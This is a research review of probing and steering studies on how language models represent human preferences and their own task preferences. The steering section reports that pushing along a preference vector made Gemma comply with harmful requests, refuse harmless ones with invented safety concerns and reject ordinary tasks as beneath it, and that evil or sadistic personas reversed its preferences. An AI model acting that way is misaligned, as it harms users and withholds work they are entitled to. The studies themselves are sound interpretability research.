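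Annotators usually agree somewhat more often on comparisons outside HH-RLHF. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports 72.6% agreement among the labelers for OpenAI's InstructGPT, which puts the ceiling between 73% and 84%. In *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, annotators agreed on 70% of helpfulness comparisons and 86% of harmlessness comparisons. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), two coauthors agreed on 78% of 200 comparisons that used HH-RLHF prompts but newer replies. So the prompts alone don't rule out higher agreement, although coauthors are more likely than strangers to share a standard. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) suggests that HH-RLHF's labels may be noisier than those of some other datasets and reports that many of the dataset's paired replies are very similar.

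Very high agreement between annotators can result from filtering. Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that κ for the helpfulness ratings in Nvidia's dataset of the same name rose from 0.465 in the initial collection to 0.791 in the final data. Clearer guidelines account for some of the rise, but the team and its vendor also discarded about half of all annotations. The κ of 0.890 in *HelpSteer3-Preference* was also measured after its developers kept only the three most similar judgments of each pair and dropped pairs on which those three still differed widely. A probe will probably score better on such data, partly because the contested cases are gone.

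People are also inconsistent in their own ratings. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched PRISM for pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same annotator. In 136 of 683 pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same reply to "Hello". Another gave scores of 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

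Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 inconsistencies on identical exchanges as "non-attitudes", meaning that the annotator had no real preference to report. Some of these annotators may have just used the scale differently on different days, which would matter less if they were comparing two replies directly. But a preference direction has nothing to represent when an annotator has no real preference.

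### Averaging over people who disagree

Much of the disagreement between annotators isn't noise. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that annotators split over which reply was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref, another preference dataset, and 24% in HelpSteer2 before filtering. In samples of the disputed pairs that they examined by hand, differences in length or detail played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disputes and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones, while errors played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively.

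Suppose correctness lies along (1, 0) and warmth along (0, 1). Half of the annotators like warmth and score replies along (1, 2). The other half find it irritating and score along (1, −2). Every annotator gives warmth twice as much weight as correctness, but the average of the two directions is (1, 0), which has no warmth component.

A Bradley–Terry model trained on everyone's choices has the same problem. Suppose the two replies in each pair differ by one unit in correctness, in warmth, in both in the same direction, or in both in opposite directions, and all four cases are equally common. The fitted direction is then about (0.62, 0), which is 63° away from each group's own direction. When a correct, cold reply is compared with a wrong, warm one, the model predicts that 65% of people will choose the correct reply, but 27% of the first group and 95% of the second would choose it. A probe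 trained on these labels would not detect that warmth affects people's choices, however clearly the network represented warmth.

In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues let the weight on each feature vary from person to person. The weight on prose instead of lists varied most, with a mean of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42. The next most variable feature had a standard deviation of 0.22. Because the average weight favours lists, it would be wrong for the estimated 18% of annotators who prefer prose. When the team used up to 16 of a person's conversations to adjust this weight alone, the AUC on that person's other choices improved by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, but it comes from a single feature, and adjusting features separately lets a developer personalise formatting without also personalising politics.

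Reward models' scores often don't reflect disagreement among annotators. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict HelpSteer2's aggregated helpfulness ratings. Its scores for the two replies differed by 1.57 points on average when annotators agreed, and still by 1.34 points when they strongly preferred opposite replies. Taking a majority vote before training removes the minority's choices, but training on every individual label did not fix the problem either.

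### Correlated ratings and the halo effect

Asking people to rate attributes separately seems like an obvious way to find out what goes into the overall judgment. HelpSteer2's annotators rated every reply for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang and colleagues report how strongly the other four correlate with helpfulness, and compare this with the original HelpSteer dataset:

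| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 |

In HelpSteer2, correctness alone accounts for 89% of the variance in helpfulness (0.943²). This is weaker evidence for a single dimension than it seems, because "correctness" is a broad category. The guidelines published with HelpSteer3-Preference define it to include completeness, following the prompt's requirements and not refusing without good reason. Under these guidelines, annotators should also account for all the other ratings when they give the overall one, so the instructions produce some of these correlations. The guidelines also specify that length should usually have no direct effect on the ranking, but 31% of the short justifications in HelpSteer3-Preference contain words about length or detail, compared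 with 49% for correctness and 50% for coherence.

The correlations also depend on the replies. Coherence probably became a weaker predictor because newer models nearly always write coherently, with an average rating of 3.64 out of 4. People may still care about coherence just as much, but it can't explain much of their preference between replies when it hardly varies.

Another possible cause is the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences ratings of individual attributes. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the term to psychologist Edward Thorndike in 1920. If annotators like the friendly Everest reply, they may rate it as more accurate without checking the temperature.

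Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found good evidence that people's judgment of one quality in a reply can affect how they rate others. As an attention check, they showed crowdworkers some replies that a model had written for a different prompt. Irrelevance doesn't make a reply's statements false, and the instructions asked people to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. The crowdworkers still marked these replies as less factual and more self-contradictory.

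Assertiveness had a similar effect. Hosking and colleagues prompted models to write more or less assertively, and themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the reply was assertive. When models wrote cautiously, the crowdworkers reported more factual errors than in ordinary replies, while the researchers found fewer. Assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with overall quality, but we can't tell from the correlation which influenced the other.

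Their study used different people for the error checks and the overall scores, and factual errors had only a small weight in the overall score. In HelpSteer2, the same annotators rated both correctness and helpfulness, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.94. The studies also differ in their tasks and definitions, but that correlation would probably be lower if separate people had supplied the two ratings.

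Changing the question people are asked may reduce bias in their labels. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that people ranked AI-generated images with attractive faces higher, but less so when they ranked by fidelity instead of aesthetic preference. Using a language model instead of people can make ratings of different qualities harder to separate. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), human ratings of coherence and consistency correlated at 0.315, while GPT-4's correlated at 0.979 when it produced them in one output, where earlier scores can influence later ones. GPT-4 also supplied the labels for UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, so a common quality axis in a model trained on such ratings could come from how GPT-4 assigned them.

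The structure of the labels doesn't determine the structure of the network. A reward model trained on LMArena could merge formatting, tone and refusals into one quantity well before its readout, even though people voted for several reasons. A network can also keep features that have little effect on the overall label. For example, Wang and colleagues trained reward models that output all five HelpSteer2 ratings from the same final hidden state, including verbosity, which has almost no correlation with helpfulness.

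## Predicting human choices from a frozen model's hidden states

Training a reward model changes the network, so a preference direction found inside it could be a product of that training. Probing a frozen language model avoids this problem, because any information the probe finds about people's choices was already in the model's hidden states.

Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, tested whether a linear probe on the hidden states of a frozen model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, could predict human choices in the HH-RLHF comparisons. The probe picked the annotator's preferred reply in 61.5% of comparisons, so the hidden states contain some information about human preference, but the signal is weak.

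### The probing procedure

The two conversations in an HH-RLHF pair are identical except for the assistant's last reply. Kirin ran the frozen model, Ouro, on each conversation separately. Unusually, Ouro applies the same 48 layers four times to every token. Kirin averaged the hidden states after each pass over the last 384 tokens of the conversation, which gave four lists of 2,048 numbers per reply. The main results use only the last pass.

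The probe is a logistic regression on the difference between the two averaged states, h_A − h_B. It is in effect a Bradley–Terry reward model in which training adjusts only the readout w. Kirin fitted w on 32,000 pairs and tested it on another 8,000. A pair counted as correct if the preferred reply scored higher, and as half correct if the two scores were equal.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 60.5% to 62.6%. Always picking the longer reply was right 51.8% of the time, and a logistic regression on the differences in length and in the size of the hidden states was right 52.9% of the time. The probe therefore measures more than length, although it may still use length in combination with other things.

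An accuracy like this doesn't identify one particular direction, because linear heads with similar benchmark scores can specialise in different things. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), which trains such heads on frozen models that process both images and text, finds that the layer and the training pairs determine which signals a head picks up.

### Scoring each reply or comparing the two

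Kirin also trained a linear probe on single replies, each labelled "chosen" or "rejected". In 60.8% of pairs, this probe gave the chosen reply the higher score. The two probes' accuracies differ by 0.7 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 1.7, so there may be no real difference.

A comparison of this kind can't show whether preference is a property of each reply or exists only in the contrast between them, because

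w·(h_A − h_B) = (w·h_A + b) − (w·h_B + b)

The left side is the probe trained on differences, and the right side is the single-reply probe, with its intercept b, used to rank a pair of replies. Both score each reply and subtract one score from the other, so they belong to the same family of functions and differ only in how they are trained.

The single-reply probe was right only 54.9% of the time when labeling one reply on its own. Some drop is expected, because a pair provides two scores instead of one. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, 60.8% accuracy on pairs would correspond to about 58% on single replies. The remaining three points probably come from features the two conversations share, such as a difficult request, which affect both scores and largely cancel when one is subtracted from the other. A bad reply may also be labeled "chosen" because the other one was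 worse.

To test whether processing the replies together helps, Kirin trained two small nonlinear networks on the 512 largest principal components of the hidden states. One scores each reply separately and subtracts the scores, f(h_A) − f(h_B). The other takes both replies as input and computes ½[g(A,B) − g(B,A)], which can represent cyclic preferences. The separate scorer reached 64.9% and the pair network 65.6%.

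Before fitting either network, Kirin decided to count the pair network's lead as real only if its whole interval was above zero, and to rule out a lead of more than one point only if the whole interval was below one. The interval was 0.0 to 1.4, which met neither condition. Two secondary comparisons, one with all four passes and one with another version of Ouro, gave leads of −0.3 and 0.0 points, and both ruled out a lead above one point. This fits the earlier evidence from Chatbot Arena that allowing for cycles hardly improves predictions.

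A clear lead would have shown that the annotators' choices depend on how the replies relate to each other, but not that the language model stores a comparison. The model processed the two conversations separately, so neither hidden state contains any information about the other reply.

### What a linear score misses

The separate nonlinear scorer reached 64.9%, compared with 61.5% for the linear probe. The gap is 3.3 points before rounding, but about one point of it comes from using the 512 components as input. On the same input, the linear probe reached 62.5% and the scorer beat it by 2.3 points, with an interval from 1.5 to 3.1. This is good evidence against a purely linear account, in which a weighted sum of these coordinates captures all the information about preference in the state.

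For example, suppose people like moderately warm replies best, so that a reply's score is

r = correctness − (warmth − 1)²

If warmth in the dataset varies symmetrically around 1, a linear probe will give it no weight, because more warmth is bad as often as it is good. A nonlinear scorer can learn that preference peaks at 1. It can also learn that warmth matters more for some requests than for others, since the averaged state usually includes part of the request as well as the reply.

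Most of the signal Kirin recovered is still linear. The linear probe scores 12.5 points above chance and the nonlinear scorer 14.9, so the linear probe achieves about 84% of the nonlinear scorer's improvement. Averaging over tokens may also have hidden a feature that is linear at one token or in an intermediate layer. Nonlinearity also doesn't favour the bundle view over the one-direction view, because a network could represent a single quantity along a curve, and many separate features can add up linearly.

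### How the first version reached 95.2%

Kirin's paper went through three versions, and the first reported far better results than the later two. Its main readout was an "evaluator", a neural network with 4.7 million parameters that reads both replies.

| Readout | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator, choosing between two replies | 95.2% | 63.9% | 64.7% |
| Linear probe on differences | 84.5% | 56.5% | 61.5% |
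| Linear probe labelling one reply at a time | 21.75% | 54.2% | 54.9% |

Version 1 trained the evaluator with the replies in random order but always tested it with the preferred reply first. Let s(c,r) be the evaluator's score with the chosen reply first, where a positive score picks the first reply. It splits into two parts:

content = ½[s(c,r) − s(r,c)]

order = ½[s(c,r) + s(r,c)]

The order part averaged 1.26. A pair with a content part of −0.5, meaning that the evaluator leaned towards the rejected reply, would still total +0.76, and version 1 would count it as a success. When Kirin reran this test, accuracy was 94.9% with the preferred reply first and 19.2% with it second. Scoring every pair in both orders and using only the content part gives 64.7% accuracy.

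Version 1 included a check for order effects. On 100 pairs, the scores in the two orders had a correlation of −0.94, which seemed consistent with a fair evaluator. But adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation, so the check could not detect this bias. The bias also made the training results misleading. Accuracy seemed to peak at 95.2% after the second pass through the data and then fall to 62.4% by the fifth, while the accuracy of the content part stayed between 63.7% and 65.3% throughout.

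The linear probes had a different problem: training data leaked into the test. For every pair, version 1 created one row with the difference h_chosen − h_rejected and another with its negative, then divided the rows at random between training and test data. A probe that has fitted one row automatically classifies its negative correctly, so part of the test repeated training examples. For the single-reply probe, the leak instead lowered accuracy to 21.75%, because in 74% of cases the other reply to the same conversation was in the training data with the opposite label, and the probe tended to predict that label. Version 1 used the 63-point gap between the probes as its main evidence that models encode preference as a comparison. Keeping both members of each pair on the same side of the split removes the leak and nearly all of the gap.

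Version 2 fixed the split but cut long conversations off after 384 tokens, which often removed the final replies, the only part that differed within a pair. This left 649 of the 8,000 test pairs with identical inputs and a score of exactly zero, and version 2 counted them all as errors. Version 3 keeps the end of the conversation and gives ties half credit. These two changes account for about four points of the improvement in the probe on differences. The rest comes from using only the last pass, since version 3 gets 60.6% with all four passes.

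### Other models and the limit set by annotators

In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) got similar results with ordinary, non-looped models. Their probes reached 58–62% on HH-RLHF in the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3 families, using only 500 labelled pairs. Probe scores before and after preference training usually differed by less than three points, so most of the information the probes pick up seems to come from earlier training.

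They compare their result with the 63% agreement between annotators and suggest that the probe is close to the ceiling, which is probably too generous. As calculated earlier, 63% agreement is compatible with a ceiling of up to 75%. Kirin's nonlinear scorer got 65% from the same kind of information, and the first version of Kirin's paper compared its evaluator with reward models that scored 72–75%. The labels are noisy, but a linear probe on frozen states also misses some predictable choices.

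The choice of dataset matters more than the choice of model. The same method reached 75–80% on Nectar and 60–63% on UltraFeedback. Both datasets use GPT-4's judgments as labels, so neither result measures how well a probe predicts human choices. Nectar's replies come from models of very different ability, so a probe could do well partly by recognising the stronger models' writing.

The results were different for PRISM, whose annotators come from many countries. Galatolo and Beloucif grouped its conversations by the annotators' location and age. In models without preference training, the average states for chosen and rejected replies were clearly separated, but in the released chat models the gap was much smaller or absent. They conclude that alignment can erase the distinctions that less typical groups care about. Their evidence is the distance between averages, though, so a probe might still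 find the preference along a direction with little variance.

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) report much higher accuracy on UltraFeedback, 77–89% for three chat models before further preference tuning. Their 10,000 pairs should help, but they also used mirrored rows, as Kirin's first version did, and don't say whether they kept both rows of a pair in the same fold during five-fold cross-validation. If they split by row, about four fifths of the test rows had their mirror image in the training data.

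The comparison of tuning methods is still interesting because the same leak would affect every model. Tuning with KTO, which learns from individual replies marked as good or bad, raised probe accuracy by 8–16 points but slightly lowered scores on MT-Bench, a test of chat ability. A preference can therefore become much easier to read from the hidden states without the model writing better replies. The tuning data also came from UltraFeedback, so the models may simply have learned to recognise which replies in that dataset were good.

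### Asking the model to judge

Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, probed models that had been asked to compare two texts. Each prompt contains the texts and a question, such as which summary is more coherent, followed by the answer "Choice 1" or "Choice 2". They run the model once with each answer and take the final-layer state at the number. They then subtract the average state for each number, which removes the difference between "1" and "2" themselves, and train a probe on the remaining difference between the two runs. A second, unsupervised probe takes the first principal component of these differences, without human labels.

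The experiments used four families of models with 0.5 to 123 billion parameters. Three datasets concern text quality (NEWSROOM and SummEval for news summaries, HANNA for short stories) and three concern common sense (ROCStories, MCTACO and CaTeRS). The unsupervised probes matched the human labels better than prompting did for every model except the smallest, Qwen 2.5 0.5B. Supervised probes trained on 5,000 examples did better still, and for the Gemma 2 models they also beat fine-tuning on the same examples. On MT-Bench, which includes human votes on chatbot answers, both kinds of probe reached an F1 score of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

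Probes don't always beat prompting. In Galatolo and Beloucif's tests, Gemma 3 4B matched Nectar's labels 85% of the time when prompted directly, while probes on its hidden states reached 78–79%. On HH-RLHF, however, every model they prompted performed at about chance, including one with 14 billion parameters.

Judging text quality is a different task from predicting one person's choice. Maiya and colleagues' text-quality questions name the criterion, and their MT-Bench labels are the majority vote of a panel. Their model has also read both texts and a proposed verdict before the probe reads its state. By contrast, an HH-RLHF label records what one crowdworker preferred by their own standard, and Kirin's model read each reply without being asked to evaluate it. So the gap between 0.8 and 61.5% doesn't show that one probing method is better than the other.

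The unsupervised probes found a shared direction that more likely represents whether the proposed answer is right than how good the text is. In Llama 3.1 70B, most of the directions from different datasets had a cosine similarity above 0.7, ignoring sign, and probes from any of the other datasets scored at least 0.98 on ROCStories. That task is to pick the more consistent ending to a story, which has little to do with good prose. Supervised probes trained on ROCStories or MCTACO also predicted the NEWSROOM ratings better (0.78) than probes trained on the other two text-quality datasets (0.63 and 0.65). A model could have one direction for whether an answer is right and still weigh many separate features to reach that answer.

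The model also doesn't seem to need these directions to judge. When Maiya and colleagues removed a probe's direction from the last token's state at every layer and prompted the model as before, its F1 score on MT-Bench changed by −0.01 to +0.03. They suggest that several other directions may carry the same information, or that the probe detects the model's reaction to an answer already in the text rather than the process that produces an answer.

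### Steering with chosen and rejected replies

The difference between the average states for chosen and rejected replies can also serve as a steering vector. La Cava and Tagarelli (2025), in *Toward Preference-Aligned Large Language Models via Residual-Based Model Steering*, built such vectors from 100 pairs of answers to maths questions and 100 pairs of answers to coding questions. Adding the maths vector at one layer improved all five models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with Llama 3.1 8B rising from 0.72 to 0.82. The coding vector improved all five models' scores on HumanEval, a coding test. These gains may be overestimates, because La Cava and Tagarelli reported the best configurations from a search over layers, token positions and steering strengths, and used reduced versions of the benchmarks.

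In these datasets, "preferred" mostly means "correct", so the results are weak evidence about taste. A general quality direction should improve both maths and coding, but the evidence for that is mixed. The coding vector raised maths scores by 4–5% in the three largest models but lowered them by 8–10% in the two smallest. The maths vector's effect on coding scores ranged from −7% to +8%.

In *Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Diaconescu (2026) applied the method to human disagreement. Diaconescu computed one population direction from 200 PRISM pairs and added it to seven middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B. At moderate strength, this moved the toxicity of the model's replies 24% closer to that of the replies people had preferred (p = 0.007). Most of the improvement was on sensitive or borderline prompts. Diaconescu takes this as evidence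 that the direction captures a value and doesn't just suppress toxicity, but simple suppression would produce the same pattern because replies to harmless questions already contain almost no toxicity. At the highest strength, the output degenerated into repetition.

Diaconescu also tested a small version of the bundle view, giving each user a separate direction made from a weighted combination of four directions, for toxicity, identity attacks, profanity and threats. One set of weights came from how strongly these traits appeared in replies the user had rated poorly, and another from a preference model fitted to 26,762 choices. Steering with the population direction raised the probability of the user's preferred reply more than that of the rejected one in 54.3% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The per-user directions did so in 59.9% and 55.3% of cases.

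With 197 cases, each figure has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so the differences are within sampling error. The population direction scores barely more than one standard error above chance, and the 59.9% is the best result among the several steering strengths tried. Reliably detecting a true gap of 5.6 points would take about 1,200 cases, or fewer if the two methods tend to succeed on the same ones.

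## A model's own axis of approval, and what remains when it is removed

Probes trained on annotators' labels measure what information a model's hidden states carry about other people's choices. Other studies leave annotators out and examine what the model itself approves of or chooses, which may differ from what people favour. A model could represent that most readers would like the friendly Everest reply and still reject its claim that water boils there at 80 °C. These studies look for an evaluative axis, a direction that separates the model's states for things it favours from its states for things it rejects. If a model relied on one such axis for every verdict, the one-direction view would be right about that model's preferences, though not necessarily about anyone else's.

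### An axis derived from value statements

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to judge 175 statements on 40 topics, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." In one version the model answered A to support a statement or B to oppose it, and in another it gave a rating from 0 to 9. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. The axis is the first principal component of these states over 134 statements, which they chose so that the model supported about as many as it opposed.

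At layer 28 of 48, this component accounted for 26.3% of the variance and correlated at 0.892 with how strongly the model leaned towards support. No other component had a correlation above 0.3. But the prompt requires a verdict, and the verdicts split evenly, so we should expect the verdict to be a large source of variation. The result doesn't show that approval would dominate if the model read the same statements without having to judge them.

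The stronger evidence for a shared axis comes from other tasks. Lu and colleagues derived a valence axis from the model's states while it classified 80 words as positive or negative, and a truth axis from its states while it checked claims like "'a' comes before 'b'". When they projected the states from the word task onto both the valence axis and the original axis, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.964. The same comparison for the truth axis gave a correlation of 0.995. They named the original axis the valence-assent axis because it seems to cover both liking something and accepting it as true.

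These figures compare scores along the axes. The axis vectors themselves correlated at only 0.556 for valence and 0.640 for truth, or angles of roughly 56° and 50°. Scores can correlate strongly even when the axes differ. For example, suppose true statements have the state (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0). Projecting them onto (0.64, 0.77) gives 0.64 and −0.64, which correlate perfectly with the scores along (1, 0), although the two directions are 50° apart. The measured overlap between the axes is still far above chance, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would correlate at about zero. So the axes probably share a component, but each task also has a large component of its own.

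The pattern held in all eight models tested, which had 3 to 72 billion parameters. The correlations between axis vectors ranged from 0.33 to 0.68 for valence and from 0.38 to 0.80 for truth. In every model, steering along the axis also changed how positively the model rated news headlines, a task not used to derive the axis.

### Is the axis only a coming "yes"?

Because the states come from the token just before the answer, the axis could simply represent that the model is about to answer "yes". Several of the paper's controls are relevant to this possibility.

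An axis derived from A/B answers also shifted choices between M and N in the headline task and ratings from 0 to 9, which rules out the simplest explanation, that the axis represents a particular output token. The prompts always assign support to A and positive sentiment to M, so a push towards the first option would produce the same shift in both letter tasks. But it wouldn't explain the ratings, because steering raised them and the highest numbers come last.

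A second control had the model choose between two words with no question attached. Steering strongly affected choices between words like "correct" and "incorrect", but had no significant effect on neutral pairs like "banana" and "apple". The order of the words varied, so this wasn't a bias towards one position. Some of the positive-negative pairs, such as "support" and "oppose", are close in meaning to yes and no, but others, such as "healthy" and "unhealthy", are not.

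The choice of layer also makes it less likely that the axis is an output signal. Lu and colleagues used layer 28 because the axes from the A/B and rating formats were most similar there (a correlation of 0.761), even though the axis correlated more strongly with the final decision in later layers. A signal for a specific answer should differ between formats.

They also checked whether scores along the axis predict the model's own answer in the alphabet task better than they predict the correct answer. The table gives the AUC for each, where 0.5 is chance.

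| Model | Share of answers correct | AUC for the model's answer | AUC for the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 69% | 0.999 | 0.719 |
| Mistral 7B | 51% | 1.000 | 0.887 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 0.986 | 0.916 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 0.969 | 0.748 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51% | 1.000 | 0.706 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 92% | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 90% | 0.978 | 0.961 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78% | 0.938 | 0.999 |

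In seven of the eight models, the scores follow the model's own answer more closely than the truth, as they would if the axis represented assent. But in the largest model, the scores separate true from false statements almost perfectly, even though the model answers 22% of the questions wrong. So in that model at least, the axis doesn't just encode the answer the model is about to give.

When the model had to reason before answering, steering also changed its reasoning. Asked whether toads are frogs, the model listed differences between the two when Lu and colleagues pushed it towards "no", and cited how the animals are classified when pushed towards "yes". In all eight models, pushing towards a false answer produced more false arguments consistent with it. If the axis only prepared the next token, it would be unlikely to affect which evidence the model brings up several sentences before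 its answer.

So the axis is more general than a "yes" token, but it could still represent agreement rather than a judgment that something is good. In almost all of these tasks, a favourable judgment and an affirmative answer coincide. Separating agreement from approval would require questions where disapproval calls for a "yes", such as "Is this statement harmful?"

### Measuring what a model would choose to do

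Gilg and colleagues avoid most of this problem by starting from choices between tasks. Their pool of 6,000 tasks consists of real ChatGPT requests, everyday instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests and requests that set values against each other. An earlier report from the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, gives the prompt, which tells the model to name the task it chooses and then complete it. The team fits the utilities μ so that

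P(A chosen over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is a close relative of the Bradley–Terry model, in which a lead of one point gives an 84% chance of being chosen instead of 73%. In the earlier report, which used 10,000 tasks and about 15 comparisons per task, utilities from repeated runs correlated at 0.94 with the original ones. Gemma-3-27B strongly preferred mathematics and fiction and avoided harmful requests.

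The probe predicts a task's utility from the hidden state at the token that closes the user's turn, when the model has been given only that task. Because the model isn't choosing between tasks, the probe can't be detecting that the model is about to answer "Task A". It might be detecting that the model is about to refuse, since the model will next either carry out the request or decline it. But when Gilg and colleagues dropped the main source of harmful requests and refitted everything, the new direction had a cosine of 0.959 with the old one. Dropping the everyday instructions changed the direction the most, giving a cosine of 0.705.

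The probe worked almost as well on unseen topics as on familiar ones in both Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. It also beat a probe trained on a separate text encoder, by a larger margin on the unseen topics. The earlier report also compares these results with the base version of Gemma, which had not been trained as an assistant. A probe on the base model's states still predicted the assistant's utilities, with a correlation of 0.63, but it lost more accuracy on new topics. Later training improved the predictions most for safety-related topics, mathematics and coding. Much of the information the probe uses must therefore come from ordinary text, even if the base model doesn't use it to choose anything.

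The probe also separates true statements from false ones, although it was trained only on choices between tasks. In Gemma, the average scores for true and false statements are 1.9 standard deviations apart. If the scores are normally distributed, a random true statement would score higher than a random false one about 91% of the time. In Qwen, the gap is 1.27 standard deviations, which corresponds to about 82%. The text-encoder probe separated the statements about as well, so the result may have little to do with the model's own evaluation, even though it seems to support the link between value and truth that Lu and colleagues reported.

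### Changing the preference but not the task

A probe could predict utilities by detecting features that the model's preferred tasks share, such as a clear question with a definite answer. If it instead measures the model's evaluation of a task, its score should change when the model's preference changes, even if the task stays the same.

Gilg and colleagues tested this with instructions like "you adore cheese" and "you hate cheese". For tasks on the named subject, the change in the probe's score correlated at about 0.95 with the change in the model's choices. The correlation was still 0.86 in a harder test with mathematics problems about cheese, where dislike of the subject conflicts with a liking for the type of task. In another test, two ten-sentence biographies differed in only one sentence, which expressed either interest in a subject or dislike of it. The task on that subject showed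 the largest shift of 50 tasks in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

These results make it unlikely that the probe just recognises kinds of task. Detecting how relevant a task is to the instructions wouldn't by itself explain why scores fall when the instruction expresses dislike.

The best-known result is that an evil persona reversed the scores, so that harmful tasks scored higher than harmless ones. On the same conversations, the text-encoder probe still scored harmless tasks higher, though the gap fell from 3.23 points under the default assistant to 1.01 under the evil persona. That suggests the reversal depends on how Gemma processes the persona, not only on the words in the conversation. However, the clean reversal appeared only in Gemma, and only when the probe was applied at the end of a reply that the experimenters had written for the model. At the end of the user's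 turn, and in Qwen at either position, the gap shrank towards zero without changing sign.

The probe also partly predicts what other personas choose. The evil persona's utilities correlate at −0.146 with the default assistant's, so a probe that only reproduced the assistant's preferences should do no better. The assistant's probe correlates at +0.243 with the evil persona's utilities when applied to the model's states under that persona. Across seven personas, all 42 transfers from one persona to another beat the corresponding baseline.

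Probes transfer only partly between personas. A probe's predictions for a new persona correlated more strongly with the tastes of the persona it was trained on (0.67 on average) than with those of the new persona (0.43). The seven probe vectors had an average cosine of only 0.09 with each other, but this doesn't by itself show that the personas have separate features for preference. If the features behind preference are correlated in the data, two probes can weight them differently and still make similar predictions. The transfer results are therefore better evidence than the cosines, and they suggest that the personas partly share these features.

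### What steering adds

Steering along the preference vector gave Gilg and colleagues almost complete control over Gemma's choices between tasks. The project's earlier report had found a shift of only about 17 percentage points, on tasks where the model was undecided. Much of the difference probably comes from which layer was steered. Steering works best at layer 23 and has little effect outside layers 17 to 26, so it comes too late at layer 32, where the probe predicts utilities best.

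The same vector affects both choices between tasks and refusals. Positive steering raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, while negative steering made the model refuse harmless ones and invent safety concerns. With strong positive steering, the model also turned down ordinary tasks as beneath it. A general attitude towards the task, rather than a mechanism specific to refusal, would explain both the change in compliance and the rejection of ordinary tasks.

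The vector's effect depends on the persona. When Gilg and colleagues used it to steer Gemma upwards, the model's answers to questions about itself rose from 3.14 to 4.9 on a scale of evilness under the evil persona, but stayed at the bottom of the scale under the default assistant. The vector seems to represent something closer to "what the current character favors" than to fixed content such as "evil" or "helpful".

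Steering almost completely failed on Qwen-3.5-122B. The probe was more accurate than the one Gilg and colleagues used to steer Gemma (0.946 against 0.874), but pushing along its direction changed choices by at most 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. Much stronger pushes changed them by at most 17 points. This was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks and six layers, and steering along a single direction tends to have weaker effects in mixture-of-experts models like Qwen, which send each token through only some of their subnetworks. But the failure could also mean that Qwen represents its preferences along this direction without using it to choose.

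The original assistant's probe gave mixed results on personas trained into the weights. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to be sadistic, and the original assistant's probe did not predict the new model's choices (correlation −0.10). The sadistic model's probe did not predict the original assistant's choices either (+0.05), although each probe worked well on its own model (0.94 and 0.71). In Llama-3.1-8B, the assistant's probe beat the baseline on all eleven fine-tuned characters, including one with hidden malice. The fine-tuning methods and model sizes both differ, so it's unclear why the probe transferred in Llama but not in Qwen.

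### Removing the direction

If preference were one direction, removing it should leave nothing for a new probe to find and should stop the model from choosing sensibly. Gilg and colleagues tested both predictions in Gemma.

For the first, they used repeated removal, training a new probe on what each removal left. Accuracy barely fell on new tasks from familiar topics, but it collapsed after the first removal on topics left out of training. They attribute this difference to the later probes relying on topic. If the model likes mathematics and dislikes harmful requests, a probe can predict many utilities by recognising those topics, but this doesn't help it with topics missing from its training data.

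This result favours one general direction over many equally good ones, but that direction could still be a weighted sum of two features rather than a single feature. As in the earlier example with correctness and warmth, removing such a sum can leave a remainder that no longer predicts it.

The topic explanation is also incomplete. The second direction tracked the preferences of 20 prompted personas about as well as the first, with median correlations of 0.55 and 0.58. A direction that represented only the topic would rank the tasks in the same order for every persona, so it could track their preferences this well only if most of the personas had similar tastes. The third direction worked for personas with positive interests (about 0.50) but mostly failed for those that reversed the assistant's preferences (about 0.16). Gilg and colleagues conclude that preferences vary between personas along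 at least two dimensions.

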